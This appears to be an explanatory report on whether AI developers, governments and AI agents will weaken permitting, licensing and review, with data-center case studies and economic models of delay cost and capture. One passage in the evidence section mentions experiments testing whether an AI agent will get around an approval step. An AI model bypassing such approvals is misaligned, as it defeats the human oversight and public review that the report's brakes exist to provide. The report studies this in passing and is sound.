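# Pressure from AI firms and AI systems on review, licensing and permitting

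## What institutional brakes are and how they fail

An institutional brake is a rule or procedure that can delay, stop or place conditions on an activity before it goes ahead. In the United States, nobody may lawfully sell a new medicine, open a nuclear plant or practice surgery without official approval. Permits for smaller activities are far more common. The law professors Eric Biber and J.B. Ruhl write in *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, published in The Regulatory Review, that local, state and federal agencies issue millions of permits.

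Artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn new attention to these approvals. The companies that build it need data centers, which are large buildings full of computers, and data centers need land, electricity and permits. In July 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to speed up federal permitting for them. *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes this order and other federal efforts. This report examines the claim that three groups have strong reasons to weaken the brakes and may succeed: AI deployers (firms or public bodies that use AI systems, including developers that run their own), governments that want AI to grow, and AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through software tools). The opposing view is that many of the brakes should be weakened anyway.

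### Review, licensing and permitting

Review is an official examination of a decision's likely effects before the decision is made. For example, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since January 1970, requires federal agencies to examine what a new highway would do to the streams, farms and houses along it before they give a state money to build it. Such a review doesn't forbid anything by itself, but when it works, it gives officials, courts and the public information in time to act on it.

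Licensing is official permission for a person, firm or product to do a kind of work or enter a market. Many American cities, for example, require each taxi to have a special license or medallion, and Barry and Pollman (2016) note in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* that the supply is typically very limited. Permitting is official permission for a particular project at a particular site, such as the building permit a family needs before adding a bedroom.

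The National Archives' text of the American *Administrative Procedure Act* counts a permit as one kind of license. Distinguishing permits from other licenses is more useful for AI, since a data center needs permits, while a product that gives medical advice may face licensing requirements.

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an administrative agency's affirmative grant of permission to do something the law would otherwise forbid. A statute gives the agency this power, the agency has discretion in using it, and courts can review its decisions. The paper places permits on a scale between exemption, where nobody needs permission, and prohibition, where nobody can get it. A general permit is near the exemption end. It covers a class of activity in advance, so anyone who fits the class may go ahead unless the agency objects. A specific permit is nearer to prohibition,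 because nobody may go ahead until the agency has studied the case and agreed. A government can therefore weaken a brake a good deal without abolishing it, by moving an activity from a specific permit to a general one.

### One data center and its approvals

Suppose a developer wants to build a data center on farmland at the edge of a Utah town. It will draw 300 megawatts, with gas turbines for everyday power and diesel generators for blackouts. The developer will need approval from more than one agency, because "no single agency approves a data center" in Utah, according to the Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026).

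The city or county reviews a proposed data center first. If the zoning already allows it, officials check the plans against existing standards, generally without a hearing. If the land needs rezoning, the local government has to make a policy decision, and the planning commission must hold a public hearing. Building and fire officials then review the fuel tanks, batteries and emergency access, and generally take no public comment.

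The turbines and generators need an air permit under New Source Review, a program of the federal Clean Air Act that requires permission before construction starts. The requirements depend on how much the equipment could emit. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the thresholds in *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026). Where the air meets federal standards, a plant counts as a "major" source at 100 or 250 tons a year of a pollutant, depending on the industry, and must then meet limits based on the best available control technology. Where the air does not meet them, the threshold is 100 tons or lower and the limits are stricter. Smaller sources go through a "minor" program that each state designs. Utah's starts at five tons a year of the common pollutants and gives the public at least 30 days to comment on a draft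 approval.

According to Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026), New Source Review often takes a year or more because of air modeling, control technology analysis, meetings and public participation. In Utah, pre-construction air monitoring at the site can add about a year. Stanford Law School's *Getting to Yes* warns developers that the air permit often takes longer than local approval and follows a separate schedule.

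Most data centers have never needed a New Source Review permit. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025, and the Congressional Research Service found 184 of these permits associated with them, the vast majority for backup diesel engines. A data center with its own gas plant is more likely to need one.

Federal rules require a study of any new power plant before it connects to the transmission system, to find out whether it would endanger reliability and what upgrades the grid would need. A very large new consumer of power may face a similar study, though as of late 2025 no federal standard governed it. Utah's utility regulator reviews some contracts for large customers in a public docket, but the state's law on large loads does not require a comment period for each project. Some developers told the trade press that generating their own power was quicker because it avoided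 part of this process. But it also makes the air permit harder to get, so that permit may act as a brake instead.

Federal review comes last and often does not happen. According to Gravel2Gavel's *A Permitting Base Checklist for Data Centers and Power Plants*, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies to projects on federal land or with federal funding. A federal permit can also trigger NEPA review, such as one to fill a protected wetland. Most private projects on private land never enter NEPA review, according to the *United States* entry on the legal reference site Ungovr.

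Because the approvals are spread out like this, neighbors' chances to be heard depend on which ones a project needs. In Utah, they can speak at a rezoning hearing, comment on an air permit or protest an application for new water rights. If the land already has the right zoning and the water comes from an existing supplier, the air permit may be their only formal chance to be heard.

### Four ways a brake can fail

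Repeal removes the rule. Compute Law Blog notes, for example, that the White House Council on Environmental Quality rescinded all its regulations on how agencies should carry out the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Each agency now writes its own regulations, but the act is still law. To repeal an act, opponents must get past every veto point, meaning any place in the political or legal process where one body can block a change.

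An exemption keeps a rule in force but removes some activities from it. In July 2026, the EPA (2026) declared in guidance that the Clean Air Act's Acid Rain Program does not apply to power plants with no connection to a public grid, which some data centers plan to use for their electricity. The agency called this a clarification of existing law. Simon (2026) reported in *This permit, common for dry cleaners...* that data centers in Texas have used a standard permit, a general permit of the kind dry cleaners commonly hold, to start up gas turbines without public notice or environmental review. A light procedure can become something close to an exemption when much bigger projects start to use it.

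A rule is hollowed out when it loses force through staffing, delegation, deadlines or exemptions while its text stays in place. For example, an agency may keep its duty to examine every application but lose half its engineers. In *Structural Deregulation*, Freeman and Jacobs (2021) describe how presidents from Nixon and Reagan to Trump in his first term have done this by leaving posts empty, sidelining experts, moving money elsewhere and burying agencies in busywork. This can happen without regulatory capture, the steering of regulation toward the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's, because a president may simply dislike the agency.

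A brake can also fail when an activity starts before approval and grows too large or too costly to stop. Uber is the best-known example. Its legal position in most cities was doubtful at best, and Barry and Pollman describe the strategy of such firms as growing "too big to ban" before regulators can respond. When New York's mayor proposed a limit in 2015, Uber used its app to mobilize riders and drivers, who sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days. The city dropped the plan, but Uber lost other fights.

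Developers can act before a new rule takes effect, just as they can act before an approval is granted. In April 2026, Virginia passed stricter standards for data centers' diesel generators, to take effect on July 1. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia’s new clean air law*, companies including Amazon and Google filed 19 applications in time to come under the old standards.

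### Three questions inside one claim

"AI will wear down the brakes" sounds like one prediction, but it bundles together three questions.

1. Is the incentive to weaken brakes strong?
2. Can those who have the incentive succeed?
3. Do weakened brakes recover?

Strong pressure on an institutional brake does not always weaken it, and the weakening does not always last. A firm may lose a lot of money with each month of delay and still fail to sway a county planning commission. A government may loosen a rule and see its successor restore it. Lasting harm depends most on whether the change can be reversed, which depends a lot on how the brake failed. Freeman and Jacobs point out that repeal usually happens in public, under procedures that allow a court challenge, and that a new administration can reverse it fairly easily. Lost staff and expertise are harder to see and slower to rebuild, and the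 courts offer little help. If they are right, a count of repealed rules will understate the damage.

### Telling reform from erosion

Erosion is a reduction in the chance that someone notices a harmful project and stops it. A change that only shortens the wait for a decision is not erosion. This test is more useful than the labels "reform" and "rollback", which depend on whether the speaker wants to loosen the rule.

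Some changes come close to pure time-saving. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* (2026) describes guidance that lets the EPA review a state's draft operating permit while the public is still commenting on it. The same people look at the same document, and they finish sooner. (There is a small catch: federal reviewers might be done before the best comment arrives.)

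Often, though, cutting the wait also cuts the scrutiny. In July 2026 the EPA proposed to let states decide whether certain minor air permits need public notice and a 30-day comment period, which federal rules had required. The proposal would not directly rewrite pollution limits, according to *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026), and it was not final in early October. A state that drops the step saves the applicant 30 days, but neighbors lose time in which they might have learned of the project and pointed out an error in the application.

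An EPA proposal from May 2026 would do both in a different way. Since 1978 the agency has barred companies from laying foundations or building other permanent structures for a major source of pollution before they have the air permit. One reason was that officials would find it very hard to refuse a permit if refusal would leave a half-built plant idle. In 1996 the agency warned that companies with "equity in the ground" could compromise permitting authorities' discretion and weaken citizens' challenges. The new proposal would let companies build parts that emit nothing, such as concrete pads, utility lines and some building shells, while the application is pending.

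The EPA now replies that Congress never mentioned such a worry. It argues that the Clean Air Act regulates things that pollute, and that companies would build early at their own risk, with the permit's emission limits unchanged. That may well be the better reading of the statute, but it doesn't address whether officials find it harder to say no to a company that has already spent a few hundred million dollars. The agency's older view that they do seems plausible. Neighbors would still get their notice under this proposal, but their objections could be less likely to stop a project.

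Loosening permit requirements can also improve scrutiny. Biber and Ruhl argue that general permits let an agency focus on the most important information, and that they make sense where each activity carries little risk. An engineer who no longer reads hundreds of routine applications has more time to examine a dangerous one.

The test also doesn't settle whether a change is worth making. Suppose a comment period delays 1,000 small projects by a month each, a month's delay costs each project $50,000, and the comments expose one harmful project that officials would have missed. Dropping the comment period counts as erosion by this test, but it also saves $50 million, so it is worth doing unless the harmful project would do more than $50 million of harm.

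### Why people defend brakes, and why others attack them

The arithmetic works only for harm that money can measure and repair, and many defenders of brakes are concerned with harm that it can't. A court can award damages for a cancer or a drained aquifer, but it cannot undo either. The EPA's proposal on minor permits would apply to some plants that sterilize equipment with ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. Even fixable problems are cheaper to address early. Before Congress wrote the 1977 clean air amendments, it heard testimony that sulfur controls cost 25 percent less when built into a new plant than when added later.

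Defenders also hold that people have a right to be heard about what happens next door. According to Simon, Omaira Garcia, who has a small ranch in Abilene, Texas, had no idea how much a construction project would change her life until its dust reached her. A hearing might not have changed the outcome, but she would have learned what was coming, and officials might have learned something from her.

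The first argument against institutional brakes is that they add cost and delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce blamed slow permits and lawsuits for driving up the price of infrastructure when it welcomed the permitting law of December 2026 (*U.S. Chamber Celebrates President Trump’s Signing of Permitting Reform into Law*, 2026). The Chamber represents businesses that build things and gave no figures, but waiting a year for an air permit does cost money, and the public pays some of that cost when the project is a power line or a clean power plant.

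Some brakes benefit incumbents. Biber and Ruhl note that the first permit is harder to get than renewals, so the burden falls on newcomers, and on small firms more than large ones. Taxi medallion owners, for example, have a reason to want few medallions issued. Neighbors can also use a procedure meant for pollution to fight a building they dislike for other reasons. Nixon Peabody's *data center site selection strategy update* (2026) counts more than 140 local groups that were blocking or delaying over $60 billion of data center investment. Developers and these groups would disagree about whether that shows the system is broken or working. Settling the question would require examining which projects would have done serious harm, which the dollar total does not show.

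### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory can show who gains from a faster approval, roughly how much, and why the few who gain a lot may organize better than the many who each lose a little, but it cannot show that those few will succeed in speeding up the approval.

Histories of past deregulation cover all three questions, and they are nearly the only evidence on recovery, which can take decades. But they are a biased sample, because historians write about the savings banks that collapsed, and few people write about a rule that survived 20 years of lobbying. Statistical studies of business influence partly correct for this because they cover hundreds of decisions, including uneventful ones. However, these studies can include only what leaves a record, and when a firm lobbies hard and gets its way, officials may already have agreed with it.

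The record of 2025 and 2026 shows what AI firms and governments have asked for and what they got, but it is too short to show whether weakened brakes recover. Much of it consists of proposals, and much of the commentary comes from law firms that advise developers or from groups that oppose those developers. Experiments on AI systems can show whether an agent will get around an approval step in a setting that researchers built, which is evidence about whether agents add pressure of their own. They don't show a company's motives, and a result for one model may not hold for the model that replaces it a few months later.

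## What a delay costs AI firms and governments

A developer that waits two years for an air permit loses money even if officials eventually grant it. The profits arrive later, and a dollar in two years is worth less than a dollar now. In AI, the profits may also shrink during the wait, because chips age and competitors sign up customers.

### The price of waiting

Let V be what a project would be worth to its owner, after all costs, if it could go ahead today. Let r be the discount rate, which is the yearly return the owner could earn elsewhere at similar risk. With continuous compounding, a wait of T years multiplies the project's value by e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. If the project also loses value at a yearly rate d while it waits, its value shrinks by a further factor of e^(−dT). The owner is left with V × e^(−(r+d)T), so the delay costs

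V(1 − e^(−(r+d)T)).

For a $10 billion project and a discount rate of 10 percent, the formula gives these losses:

| Length of delay | Loss if d = 0 | Loss if d = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $83 million | $330 million |
| 6 months | $490 million | $1.8 billion |
| 1 year | $950 million | $3.3 billion |
| 2 years | $1.8 billion | $5.5 billion |

The numbers are illustrative, and d is the hardest to estimate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate that the price of computing hardware halves about every two and a half years. That corresponds to a d of about 28 percent for a developer whose chips are already in a warehouse. A developer that hasn't ordered its chips loses less by waiting, because it can buy better ones later.

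The rate at which AI performance gets cheaper is too high to use for d, because a data center can run newer and cheaper AI models on the chips it already has. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a running list of the research group's reports. If d were that high, the project would lose more than 99 percent of its value in two years.

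If lobbying raises the chance of avoiding the two-year delay by five percentage points, say from 40 to 45 percent, the increase is worth about $275 million to the developer with d at 30 percent (5 percent of $5.5 billion) and about $90 million with d at zero. A sensible firm would pay no more than these amounts for the lobbying. Whether lobbying raises the chance that much has to be judged from studies of its measured returns.

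The developer's loss also differs from the public's loss. If a customer goes to a competitor during the delay, the first developer loses a sale but the customer still gets the service. So part of d is money that moves from one firm to another, and firms may push for speed harder than the public interest justifies. But V leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay, and they lose some of that during a delay too.

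### What weakens the incentive

Firms can free-ride on one another's lobbying. If a looser rule would save ten developers $500 million each, every one of them would like the other nine to pay for the campaign. This problem is serious when a campaign costs more than any single firm stands to gain. It is much less serious when the campaign costs $50 million, since one large developer would come out ahead by paying for all of it. (That is part of why concentrated interests tend to organize better than diffuse ones.)

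A developer that fears losing customers to rivals gains more from a waiver for its own site than from a looser rule that also lets those rivals build sooner. Firms are therefore likely to spend most readily on their own permits and leave general reform to trade associations.

Other things may delay the project too, so T should count only the extra time that the permit adds. If the permit takes two years and the gas turbines take 18 months to arrive, the permit adds six months, and the loss in the example falls from $5.5 billion to $1.8 billion. If the turbines take more than two years, the permit adds no time, so a faster one would save no money.

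DGA Group's *2026 AI Decrypted Report* (2026) forecast that the main bottleneck for AI would shift from chips toward power. This is a consultancy's prediction and deserves only modest weight. Permits would still matter if it proved right, because power is scarce partly for lack of permitted power plants and grid connections. A shortage of turbines would weaken the pressure on air permits, and a shortage of chips would weaken it on nearly all permits.

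Firms sometimes want approval procedures. The Human Technology Institute's *AI productivity and regulatory certainty* presents clear rules as a foundation for investment in AI, since a company can plan around a rule it understands. An approval can also reassure nervous customers. It can give the firm something to show a judge too, which could be valuable for generative AI because it has no equivalent of Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Pethokoukis's *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI* relays this point from the law professor Eric Goldman.

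Goldman also expects large AI companies to welcome some regulation because compliance costs drive out smaller rivals. That would be regulatory capture that adds rules, and it can easily coexist with pressure to remove others. A big developer might sensibly favor both a demanding license for AI models, which it can afford and a startup can't, and a building permit that takes only three weeks.

### Could regulation hold back explosive growth?

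The sums above concern one project. Some economists and AI researchers have asked whether any regulation could survive if a transformation of the whole economy were at stake.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present rate. At 30 percent, the world economy would double in under three years. Davidson argues that until about 1880, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then richer families began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people. AI systems that could do people's work would restore this feedback loop, because firms could spend their output on more AI workers.

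Davidson considered the objection that regulation or some other bottleneck would prevent 30 percent annual growth, and replied that there would be "huge incentives to remove bottlenecks to growth" and that a single country that removed them would be enough. Other countries would notice, because if a country with a tenth of world output grew by 30 percent a year while the rest grew by 3 percent, it would make up half the world economy in less than ten years. Davidson put the chance that a bottleneck would prevent 30 percent growth at under half, but admitted spending very little time on the question.

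Erdil and Besiroglu saw serious reasons why regulation might block explosive growth: training advanced AI needs a great deal of computing equipment, which is hard to hide, and a frightening accident could push governments to act. They still judged this outcome "unlikely", because states want powerful AI for their security and the potential economic gains are larger than from any recent invention. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given result. Erdil and Besiroglu cited estimates that this efficiency doubles every 9 to 16 months, so a rule aimed at large training runs would have to cover smaller and smaller ones.

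They compare AI regulation to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, rather than to the regulation of nuclear power. Their historical example is England's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers carried machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s to the 1840s, when the government gave up and repealed it.

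This evidence is weaker for permits than for AI as a whole. The English ban on exporting machines failed because people could hide them. A developer cannot hide a 300-megawatt data center from a county planning commission, because it stands in one place, needs a grid connection or its own power plant, and has neighbors. In those respects it is much more like a nuclear power station than a warhead, however strong the incentive to build it. Erdil and Besiroglu also count regulation as blocking explosive growth only if it holds for several decades, and they accept that it may delay AI's economic impact. Regulation that held for ten years would not meet that standard, but it would still matter a lot to the people it protects.

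### Why the last rules may face the most pressure

Regulation could also leave most of the economy open to AI and reserve some tasks for people, such as ruling on a court case or approving a prescription. Erdil and Besiroglu's simple model of automation in general can be applied to this case. Let f be the share of tasks that AI cannot take over, and let ρ describe how well one task can substitute for another, with negative values meaning that the economy needs some of every task. If AI supplies unlimited work on all the other tasks, and people move to the tasks that remain, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ).

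With ρ at −1, a value they consider plausible, output can rise by a factor of 1/f², where f is the share of tasks that law reserves for people. Output can rise 4-fold if that share is half, 25-fold if it is a fifth, and 100-fold if it is a tenth. Moving from a fifth to a tenth adds far more output than opening the first half of tasks to automation. If the model is roughly right, pressure on the remaining rules would grow as automation spread, because each rule would hold back more output.

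There are good reasons not to take those multiples literally. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that AI will not supply unlimited work. If it added nine times the present effort on each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with no rules. A similar analysis, *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, finds that partial automation can produce a temporary surge, but the slowest task sets the long-run growth rate.

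People defending the last remaining rules would also have more at stake. In the model, everyone who still works does one of the protected tasks, and those tasks are extremely valuable. A doctor, for example, would have a strong reason to defend licensing if a license were so valuable. *Anti-automation policy as a bottleneck to economic growth* suggests that such workers might win rules that preserve their jobs, though probably not in every country.

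### The case that barriers will keep holding

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI's transformative effects would take decades. They distinguish inventing a capability from building a product on it, and both from the slow work of learning to use the product and changing organizations and laws to suit it.

In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a better model can't remove a barrier that lies outside the model. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite enormous and obvious costs. Even large gains can go unrealized for decades when many separate bodies have to act and none of them receives most of the benefit.

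NEPA has a similar history. Developers had regularly complained about its costs since the 1970s. Pethokoukis, who dislikes the law, complained that half a century after it took effect reformers were "only nibbling" at its edges. The White House's later repeal of the NEPA regulations shows that a rule can stay in place for decades under pressure and then be greatly weakened in a short time.

Much of the disagreement comes from different starting points. Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, starts from the total gain and infers that someone will find a way to collect it. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the people who would have to change their behavior and find that most have no special reason to hurry. The first approach is more convincing about what a determined national government might do over 30 years, and the second about what a hospital or a county will do over the next year.

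In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan again listed regulation among the limits on AI's economic speed, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They discussed the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that economic growth was average and American unemployment was below 5 percent, as one would expect with an ordinary new technology. They also blamed decades of accumulating veto points for hobbling the American government, and noted that presidents get around this by acting alone. That is a problem for anyone who relies on veto points to protect rules that slow AI, because a president could bypass them to speed AI up as well as to restrict it.

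Epoch AI's reports from later in the year are more favorable to fast change. In an August survey of 1,106 employed American adults, one in five said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. In October the group estimated that chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million advanced AI agents at once. The American labor force is about 165 million people, though an agent is not equivalent to a worker. But Epoch AI also found a new obstacle unrelated to regulation. Even millions of automated researchers might make limited progress if nobody can divide up the work and combine the results.

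Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems with little human help. They think outside barriers would still apply. They are probably right about zoning hearings, at least for a while, because a more capable model doesn't shorten the required notice period.

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) describe GATE, an Epoch AI model in which growth surges more easily than they had expected. However, GATE leaves out regulation, and the essay *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that legal and social friction is exactly what such a model should include. GATE can show how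 much a country might gain by removing these obstacles, but it can't predict whether the country would remove them.

### Governments have their own reasons to hurry

Governments write and enforce the rules on review, licensing and permitting, but they also gain or lose from what those rules hold back. Explosive economic growth can't yet be what motivates them if they don't expect it, and the American government does not seem to be acting on a belief in it. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of its annual economic report, acknowledged that AI able to do every human task could bring explosive growth, but left that possibility outside the scope of its analysis. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation's *Artificial intelligence*, a review of the economic literature, called AI's effects on growth uncertain and warned that output and people's welfare may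 diverge.

Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking had already reached 1.4 percent of American output in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. A president who wants good economic news has a reason to keep that investment going. Elections give politicians another reason to hurry. If a two-year delay pushes a data center's opening past the end of a governor's term, the governor loses all the credit for it, even if the state loses little.

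Rivalry between states differs from a desire for growth because each state wants to be ahead of the other. Two governments that would both prefer to keep careful reviews might still loosen them, each for fear that the other will. Erdil and Besiroglu expect this fear to make any international effort to slow AI imperfect.

Rivalry between countries need not lead only to looser rules, because a government can also try to slow its rival. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed both export controls on chips and a deal with China. The deal would require safety tests before release and limit how fast companies may use AI to automate AI development. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* discusses this proposal and argues that any practical plan to control the pace of AI development needs a policy on China. If so, rivalry makes it hard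 for one country to maintain limits on AI development alone, and gives it a reason to seek shared limits.

The argument about rivalry with China is much weaker for a single building. Another year of review for one Utah data center would hardly change the balance between the United States and China, though a year's delay for all U.S. data centers might. Officials can still invoke China in every case, and the neighbors have no easy way to answer.

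Governments share the cost of delay through lost tax revenue. If a national government would collect a fifth of the value of the $10 billion project, it loses $1.1 billion when the project loses $5.5 billion. It loses much less if the business goes to another firm in the same country. But a town or state loses its revenue whenever the developer chooses a neighboring one, so local governments may compete to approve projects even when the country as a whole gains nothing.

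Ministries within a government rarely agree on what a delay costs. *Power fragmentation and the resource curse* studies countries where a finance minister tries to protect tax revenue and a mining minister tries to attract investors with tax breaks. Where the mining minister was closer to the country's leader, by birthplace or ethnicity, the state gave up significantly more revenue. An official whose job is to promote an industry may give away the revenue that was supposed to justify promoting it. A ministry in charge of AI investment would probably be tempted to make similar concessions on reviews as well as taxes.

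### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that governments build schools, courts and roads partly because productive citizens pay taxes and partly because citizens can threaten a government's hold on power. It predicts that if AI does most of the work, the taxes will come from AI companies and governments will have less reason to invest in people. The argument closely resembles gradual disempowerment, the idea that people lose influence as institutions stop needing them.

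Drago and Laine write mainly about education, wages and welfare, but the same logic would apply to permits. A government that needs healthy workers has a financial reason to care how much a gas turbine pollutes the air. If its revenue comes from the data center next to the turbine instead, the government has less reason to care about the pollution and a new reason to please the data center's owner.

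Their model is the "resource curse" of states that live on oil or minerals. By their figures, Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its state revenue from oil and Norway about 30 percent. Research on such states supports part of the argument. Nusrat Molla, a researcher at Princeton's Andlinger Center, reports that each 1 percent of national output earned from resources is associated with a fall of 0.2 percentage points in tax revenue as a share of output. A country that earns 20 percent of its output from oil would therefore collect about 4 percentage points less of its output in tax. Molla adds that citizens who pay less tax have less incentive to hold the government to account. The effect is only partial, since these governments still tax their people.

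However, oil revenue doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Drago and Laine themselves quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, just over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did.

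Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. Norway is the best-known example. This is reassuring for the United States and other established democracies, because residents who object to a power plant can vote whether or not the government needs their income tax.

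Drago and Laine reply that AI would be worse than oil. AI doesn't run out, so governments have less reason to build up other industries, and it could help a government detect and suppress a revolt. They may be right about autocracies. Norway is also an imperfect test of their idea, because most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil and its economy still needs workers. Every rich country so far has needed its people's labor, so no historical case can rule out the curse.

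Unlike an oil field, which can't move and so can be taxed heavily, an AI developer that hasn't yet chosen a site can threaten to build somewhere else. It may then win low taxes as well as loose permits. The government would be under pressure to weaken its review, licensing and permitting, but wouldn't get the revenue that was supposed to replace what its taxpayers pay.

The curse is still a forecast, and it can't explain much of what governments are doing about permits today. In 2022, corporate taxes from all industries combined made up only 11.5 percent of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

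## How industries weaken rules, and what protects rules

A government that gets little revenue from an industry may still loosen rules for it, because the industry lobbies hard and the people the rules protect mostly don't. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake can out-organize a much larger one.

### Ten firms against 100 million people

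Suppose a clean air rule costs ten firms $1 billion each and gives 100 million people benefits worth $200 each. The public gains $20 billion and the firms lose $10 billion, so the rule is worth keeping. If each of those people gave one dollar to defend it, they would have $100 million to spend.

But suppose one of those people considers writing to a senator. If the letter raises the rule's chance of survival by one in a million, it is worth a fiftieth of a cent to the writer. And if other people save the rule, the writer will breathe the cleaner air anyway. A firm with $1 billion at stake gains $10 million from each percentage point it adds to the chance of repeal. Firms can free-ride on one another too, but each gets a tenth of the benefit of its own lobbying, while a citizen who defends the rule gets only a hundred-millionth of the benefit of doing so.

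George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) built on this logic. Stigler argued that industries get regulation from political parties in exchange for the votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, that parties need. A politician who refuses favors to ten large industries gives all ten a reason to back an opponent. Voters pay for the favors, but each of them loses too little to study the matter, and they can't vote on one favor at a time. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

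That was too sweeping, and an anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The Clean Air Act and NEPA cost powerful industries a great deal and mostly benefit scattered people. Stigler did allow for exceptions, and the article suggests two ways around the free-rider problem. An association can sell its members useful services and lobby on the side, though Stigler noted that nobody had tested this theory. And when a group is as large as the nation's farmers, a political party may organize it in the hope of winning its votes. A party could do the same for people who want clean air.

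### Why neither side gets everything

Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* gives an example that Stigler's theory couldn't explain. Regulators made electric utilities charge customers the same rate whether they lived next to the grid or 500 miles away, which was not in the utilities' interest. In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman proposed a more general model, in which a politician wants support from both the industry and its customers and trades one off against the other.

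In the model, the politician sets the price of a regulated product. A higher price increases the industry's profit and wins its support, but loses support from consumers. The politician raises the price until another dollar would lose as much support as it gains.

If a monopoly has no costs and sells 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, its profit, p(100 − p), peaks at $2,500 when the price is $50. Cutting the price to $49 costs the firm only $1 of profit but makes consumers about $50 better off. A politician who wants support from both would therefore set the price below $50, even if the firm is very well organized. The politician would also keep the price above zero, the consumers' ideal, as long as a dollar of profit wins more support than a dollar of consumer gains. The politician's best price is about $33 if it wins twice as much support, and about $47 if it wins ten times as much.

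The same reasoning can apply to approvals. Cutting a comment period from 30 days to 25 pleases developers and may do the neighbors little harm, but removing the last five days would take away their only chance to object. A politician who needs both groups will therefore tend to shorten the period rather than abolish it. If delay becomes much more expensive for developers, as it may have for those whose chips are aging in warehouses, the politician can be expected to give them more of what they want, but not everything.

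### The regulator who reports nothing

In Peltzman's model, the politician knows what would be lost with each choice, but a legislature often has to rely on an agency to find out. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (a 1988 working paper, published as a journal article in 1991), Laffont and Tirole asked what happens when a firm can pay the agency to keep quiet.

In their model, Congress pays a firm to produce something. The firm's costs may be low or high, and only the firm knows which. If Congress never finds out, a low-cost firm can earn extra profit by posing as a high-cost one. The agency investigates, and with some probability it finds proof of the firm's true costs. It can't fake the proof, but it can hide it by reporting that it found nothing. The firm would be willing to reward the agency for that report. Outright bribes are rare, so the reward is more likely to be a future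 job, help for a friendly politician, or an absence of public criticism.

Congress can outbid the firm by rewarding the agency for proof. Suppose the agency's silence is worth $100 million to the firm, and each dollar of benefit to officials costs the firm $2 because illegal or roundabout payments are wasteful. The firm can then offer officials at most $50 million of benefit, so Congress has to offer a reward of at least that much. In general the reward must be at least

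S/(1 + λ),

where S is what silence is worth to the firm and λ is the waste on each dollar of favors (here, λ = 1).

Because such rewards are expensive, Congress also has a reason to reduce S. It can do this by giving the firm a smaller share of any savings it makes, which leaves less profit to hide. The firm then works less hard to cut its costs, so the threat of capture can raise costs even if nobody takes a bribe.

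In this model, groups have more influence when they want the facts hidden than when they want them known. A firm can buy the agency's silence, but the agency has nothing to sell to consumers who want the truth, so even well-organized consumers have no influence. This assumes Congress has already arranged to reward honest reports. Where it hasn't, consumers would have good reason to pay for their own investigations.

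A firm's promise to give an official a job later is hard to enforce, since the firm can break it once the official has done the favor. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that hiring former officials, unlike bribing them, is public. A firm that keeps its promise to one official therefore shows the next one that it rewards officials who accommodate it.

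Laffont and Tirole take the agency's chance of finding proof as given, but suggest that its budget for investigation could determine that chance. If a budget cut lowers it from 80 to 40 percent, the agency will find no proof 60 percent of the time instead of 20, and so will stay silent more often without the firm having to bribe anyone. Hollowing out an agency can therefore have the same effect as capturing it.

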